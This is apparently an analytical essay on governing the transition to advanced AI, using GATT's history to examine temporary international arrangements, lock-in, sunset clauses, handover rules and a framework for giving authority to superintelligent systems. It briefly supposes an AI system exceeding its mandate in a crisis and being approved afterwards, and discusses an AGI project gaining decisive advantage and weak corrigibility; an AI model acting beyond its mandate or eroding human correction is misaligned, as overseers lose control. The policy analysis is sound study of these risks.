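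GATT did considerable good over its long life. The negotiating round of the 1970s reduced the average industrial tariff in nine major markets to 4.7 percent, and world trade grew by about 8 percent a year in the 1950s and 1960s. The WTO calls GATT's success in freeing trade "incontestable", but the WTO is GATT's successor and so not a neutral judge. Trade would probably have grown after the war anyway. GATT did little to open trade in farm products and did not cover services. A government that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. GATT created a working party on trade and the environment in 1971, but according to Aaronson it did not meet until 1991.

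By the early 1980s the rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) no longer fitted world trade, and its members took more than a decade to replace them. Trade could survive that delay, but governments might not have as much time in an intelligence explosion.

### When a strong party leaves

None of the four governments that left GATT was essential to it. Exits by more important members of other international organizations have since become common. United Nations University (2026) cites Britain's departure from the European Union and American withdrawals from bodies such as the World Health Organization.

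An international organisation can survive a member's departure. In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas used data on withdrawals from 1815 to 2014 and found that one departure could leave an organisation's lifespan unchanged, while several raised the risk of its death. When a dominant regional power left, the remaining members sometimes responded with reform. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* suggests that this is because the departing state often disagreed with the others, who may then band together. In *After Exit*, Heinkelmann-Wild (2021) finds that some institutions decayed after American withdrawal while others survived, and he links survival to alternative leaders and to the institutions' authority.

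This evidence is fairly reassuring about a chip registry, which American allies could keep running if the United States withdrew, as long as the main chipmakers kept reporting to it. It is much less reassuring about an AGI project like the one MacAskill proposes. The average organisation can do without any one member, but half of this project's data centres would be in the United States.

The leading country could also become more tempted to leave as the project succeeds. Suppose the project is worth 100 units and the leading country owns 52 percent. If going alone would be worth 40 units, the country stays. If its lead grows until going alone is worth 70, it leaves unless its partners can reduce that value by more than 18 units. They could refuse to sell it chips and chip-making machines, but the chips it already had would keep working. In a transition lasting six months, most of the harm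 from this refusal would come too late to matter.

### How lock-in works

An arrangement is locked in when it has become very hard to change, whether or not it is good. GATT's exemption for existing laws came close to this, although GATT as a whole was not locked in, since any member could leave within sixty days. In 1949 a working party let Brazil keep taxes that discriminated against imports for as long as it applied GATT only provisionally, because a 1945 law required the taxes. Governments with such laws therefore had a reason to keep GATT provisional. In 1955 members agreed unanimously that governments could keep their old laws even if they accepted GATT permanently. The United States was still claiming the exemption in a dispute over alcohol that ended in 1992.

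Staff also defend their organisation's budget because their jobs depend on it, and they usually know more about the work than the legislators who would close it down. The ITO's interim secretariat had essentially finished its preparatory work by 1949, but it went on to administer GATT, which was useful. An AI inspectorate might also find useful work after the transition, but its staff would be poor judges of whether it was still needed.

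Owners also defend their shares, because a large shareholder can lose far more from a handover than any one member of the public gains. Imagine a handover that would cost the shareholders of an AGI company $1 trillion and give each of the world's 8 billion people $250, or $2 trillion in total. The world would gain overall, but an investor with 1 percent of the company would lose $10 billion and could afford to lobby heavily against the handover. Hardly anyone would campaign as hard for $250. Under open global investment, the investors would include governments and politicians, who could obstruct the handover themselves.

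Budgets and shares make temporary arrangements hard to change. AI could make change impossible by letting people in power enforce their rules more completely than any government has before. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. They have also had to tolerate some disobedience, which can show that a rule is bad. For example, GATT members exploited its loopholes in agriculture so heavily that this helped persuade them to negotiate a new system. If AI systems could detect and punish every evasion, a bad rule might cause just as much harm with much less visible pressure to change it.

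### The first AGI project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first AGI project might turn into a world government. If the project's developers can align an AGI system, somebody must decide what to align it to. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then control the AGI and the later systems it helped to build. If superintelligence followed quickly, the project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. It might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. Nobody could then force the project's leaders to give power back, though they could still choose to.

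This outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts and how little the project needs from outsiders. Suppose a rival is six months behind when AI begins to speed up the leader's research. If research becomes one and a half times as fast, the leader will make nine months' worth of ordinary progress before the rival reaches the same point. If it becomes ten times as fast, the leader will make five years' worth. Even that might not let the leader dominate the world if it still needed foreign chip factories, or if progress stalled and the rival caught up. Forethought claims only that the evidence doesn't rule out a fast, long and concentrated explosion.

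A company-run project is the least likely to become a world government, because the company's own government can watch it and take it over. If one government ran the project, other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts for chip-making, unless it shared the model. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to threaten. The democratic coalition that Forethought recommends as a protection against dictatorship is therefore also more likely than a company or a single government to end up governing the world.

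Forethought would accept that risk because it thinks the greatest danger is rule by one person. Moving from one ruler to a coalition that represents a hundred million people increases representation a hundred-million-fold, while going from hundreds of millions to everyone increases it only about tenfold. That ratio is a poor measure of fairness to the billions of people left out. Forethought also recommends fixing each country's votes so that no country can take control by rapidly creating new citizens, including digital ones. But fixed votes could become badly out of proportion to population, which is another reason to make the arrangement temporary.

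### Keeping an arrangement temporary

The best-known device is a sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless somebody renews it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives the Roman dictatorship as an example. In an emergency the Senate could appoint a dictator for at most six months to preserve the constitution, not change it. Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But the limit worked only because other Romans could punish a dictator who stayed on. Modern emergency powers have often outlasted their emergencies because they are easier to grant than to end. The leaders of an AGI project might be strong enough to ignore a sunset date.

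A sunset clause can also work as written and still remove protection when it is most needed. Suppose Congress lets an agency stop dangerous training runs until 31 December 2031, and an intelligence explosion begins that October. Companies that dislike the agency could end this power by delaying a renewal vote for three months, without having to persuade Congress to abolish the agency. Frequent renewals add to the risk even in quiet times. If a law needs renewal every two years and each vote has an independent 90 percent chance of passing, its chance of surviving five votes is 59 percent (0.9^5).

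One solution is to set an expiry date for the powers that officials could most easily abuse, such as secrecy or the seizure of companies, and to keep basic protections in force until something replaces them. Incident reporting and limits on training would then continue even if the legislature were deadlocked. Some powers are hard to classify, because an official could stop a training run either to protect the public or to help a favoured company.

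Expiry can also be tied to the start of a successor. This prevents a gap between the two, but the temporary arrangement persists if the successor never arrives. In December 1994 GATT's members decided that the old agreement would end one year after the WTO's rules took effect, with an extension of at most one more year. The 1947 handover condition had relied on the same idea, but that successor never came into being and GATT stayed in force.

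Scheduled reviews make people reconsider an arrangement, but they can end without a decision, as GATT reviews repeatedly did. Reviewers may also have to rely on information from the body under review. Reviews would probably achieve more if reviewers had to put a specific alternative to a vote.

Requiring a supermajority for renewal prevents a narrow majority from holding on to interim powers. In MacAskill's project the United States would have 52 percent of the votes, so a two-thirds rule would stop it from renewing the arrangement alone. But the other members would have at most 48 percent, so the United States could end the project by refusing to renew it, and it might be strongly tempted to do so if it got to keep the data centres on its territory. A second rule would be needed on who got the chips and models afterwards, and it would be hard to enforce against the country that had them.

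Divided control makes a seizure harder but can obstruct a handover. If six of nine founders must agree before anyone can unlock a model, any four can keep it from a successor body. They might distrust the successor or want something in return. Divided control also fails if enough keyholders work together to keep power for themselves.

Whether a handover condition works depends on its wording and on what happens if nobody acts. In the draft treaty Forethought published, a five-year countdown to lasting arrangements starts when an expert committee decides that AGI has arrived. The draft defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. If robots remained bad at plumbing, the countdown might not start until long after the project's AI had surpassed every human researcher. The draft also sets no consequence for missing the deadline.

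The rules could cut the leading country's share of votes every year until members agreed on a successor arrangement. At five points a year, the United States would fall from 52 percent to 37 percent after three years, giving it a reason to settle. Like the other devices, this would work only while the leading country still obeyed the rules. The best time for a handover is therefore before any member can safely ignore the others, even though people would know more about the long run if they waited.

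### Who may declare the stage over

The project's leaders would know the most about its systems, but they would have reasons to misjudge when superintelligence had arrived. They could keep their interim powers by denying that it had arrived, or escape interim limits by announcing it early. The host government would face similar temptations.

Experts can judge whether superintelligence has arrived, as long as they can test the systems themselves. But that judgment wouldn't settle what political order should come next, or whether a proposed one was fair, so a different body should decide those questions. Several governments could appoint the experts, and a wider assembly, including countries outside the project, could decide what replaces the interim arrangement. Until both had acted, existing protections would continue and nobody would gain new powers. This still favours countries that like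 the interim arrangement, since they could delay the assembly, but it is safer than letting the project decide alone.

The experts might eventually need AI to evaluate AI. People could then be tempted to let AI systems make the decision as well as inform it.

### What would justify giving authority to AI

Rost argues that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. He explores what happens without this similarity by imagining a superintelligent system with a limited job, such as checking compliance with a treaty. People could override or dissolve the system, and would have to reauthorise it regularly. He assumes the system at least tries to do its job, then judges it by six requirements.

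| Requirement | Question | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people assess the reasons for its decisions? | Not if they can't understand its reasoning; needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can overseers see what it does, demand reasons and impose penalties? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Unsolved; depends on technical progress |
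| Non-domination | Can people contest its decisions, so that it can't interfere at will? | Not if it far outperforms them; needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't? | Its limits tend to erode; better design may help |
| Resilience | Can the rest of the system cope if it fails? | A single system is a single point of failure; better design may help |

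Rost treats all six requirements as necessary, though he accepts that existing institutions don't fully meet them. A central bank, for example, may explain its decisions poorly but still answer to a legislature that can replace its leaders. With a superintelligent system, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination could fail together, because all three depend on people being able to judge its decisions. Three checks that each fail 20 percent of the time would all fail at once less than 1 percent of the time if they were independent (0.2^3), but could do so 20 percent of the time if their failures had the same cause.

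Superior knowledge alone doesn't give anyone the right to govern. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a computer program's risk scores in sentencing, but it required warnings about the program's limits and did not allow the scores to determine the sentence. A good track record is a better argument for authority, if people can check it independently. If an AI system reports an illegal data centre, for instance, inspectors can visit the site, but it would be harder to check whether the system had divided the resources of outer space fairly. Rost suggests restricting such a system to areas where people can judge the results, and having several systems check one another.

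Regular reauthorisation might not keep an AI system's role limited. A legislature that saw the system do well could lawfully keep giving it more tasks. In a crisis, the system might exceed its mandate and receive approval afterwards because it had succeeded. Even if each decision were reasonable, people could lose the ability to govern without the system.

Some of the failures in Rost's framework follow from his definition, because he calls the gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer judge the system well enough to govern it. In reply to a related charge of circularity, he says his requirements give varied results for existing institutions, with central banks largely meeting the one for accountability. This shows that the framework can distinguish between institutions, but not where the gap becomes radical. He also considers only one system and leaves out international politics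 and the transition to superintelligence.

Leaving out the transition matters most for intermediate governance, because the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can check would probably grow over time. Inspectors might be able to check an AI system's work in January but not its replacement's work in December, even if both systems had the same legal powers. An AI system's authority should therefore expire whenever developers replace or substantially change the model, and people should renew it only after showing that they can check the new system's work.
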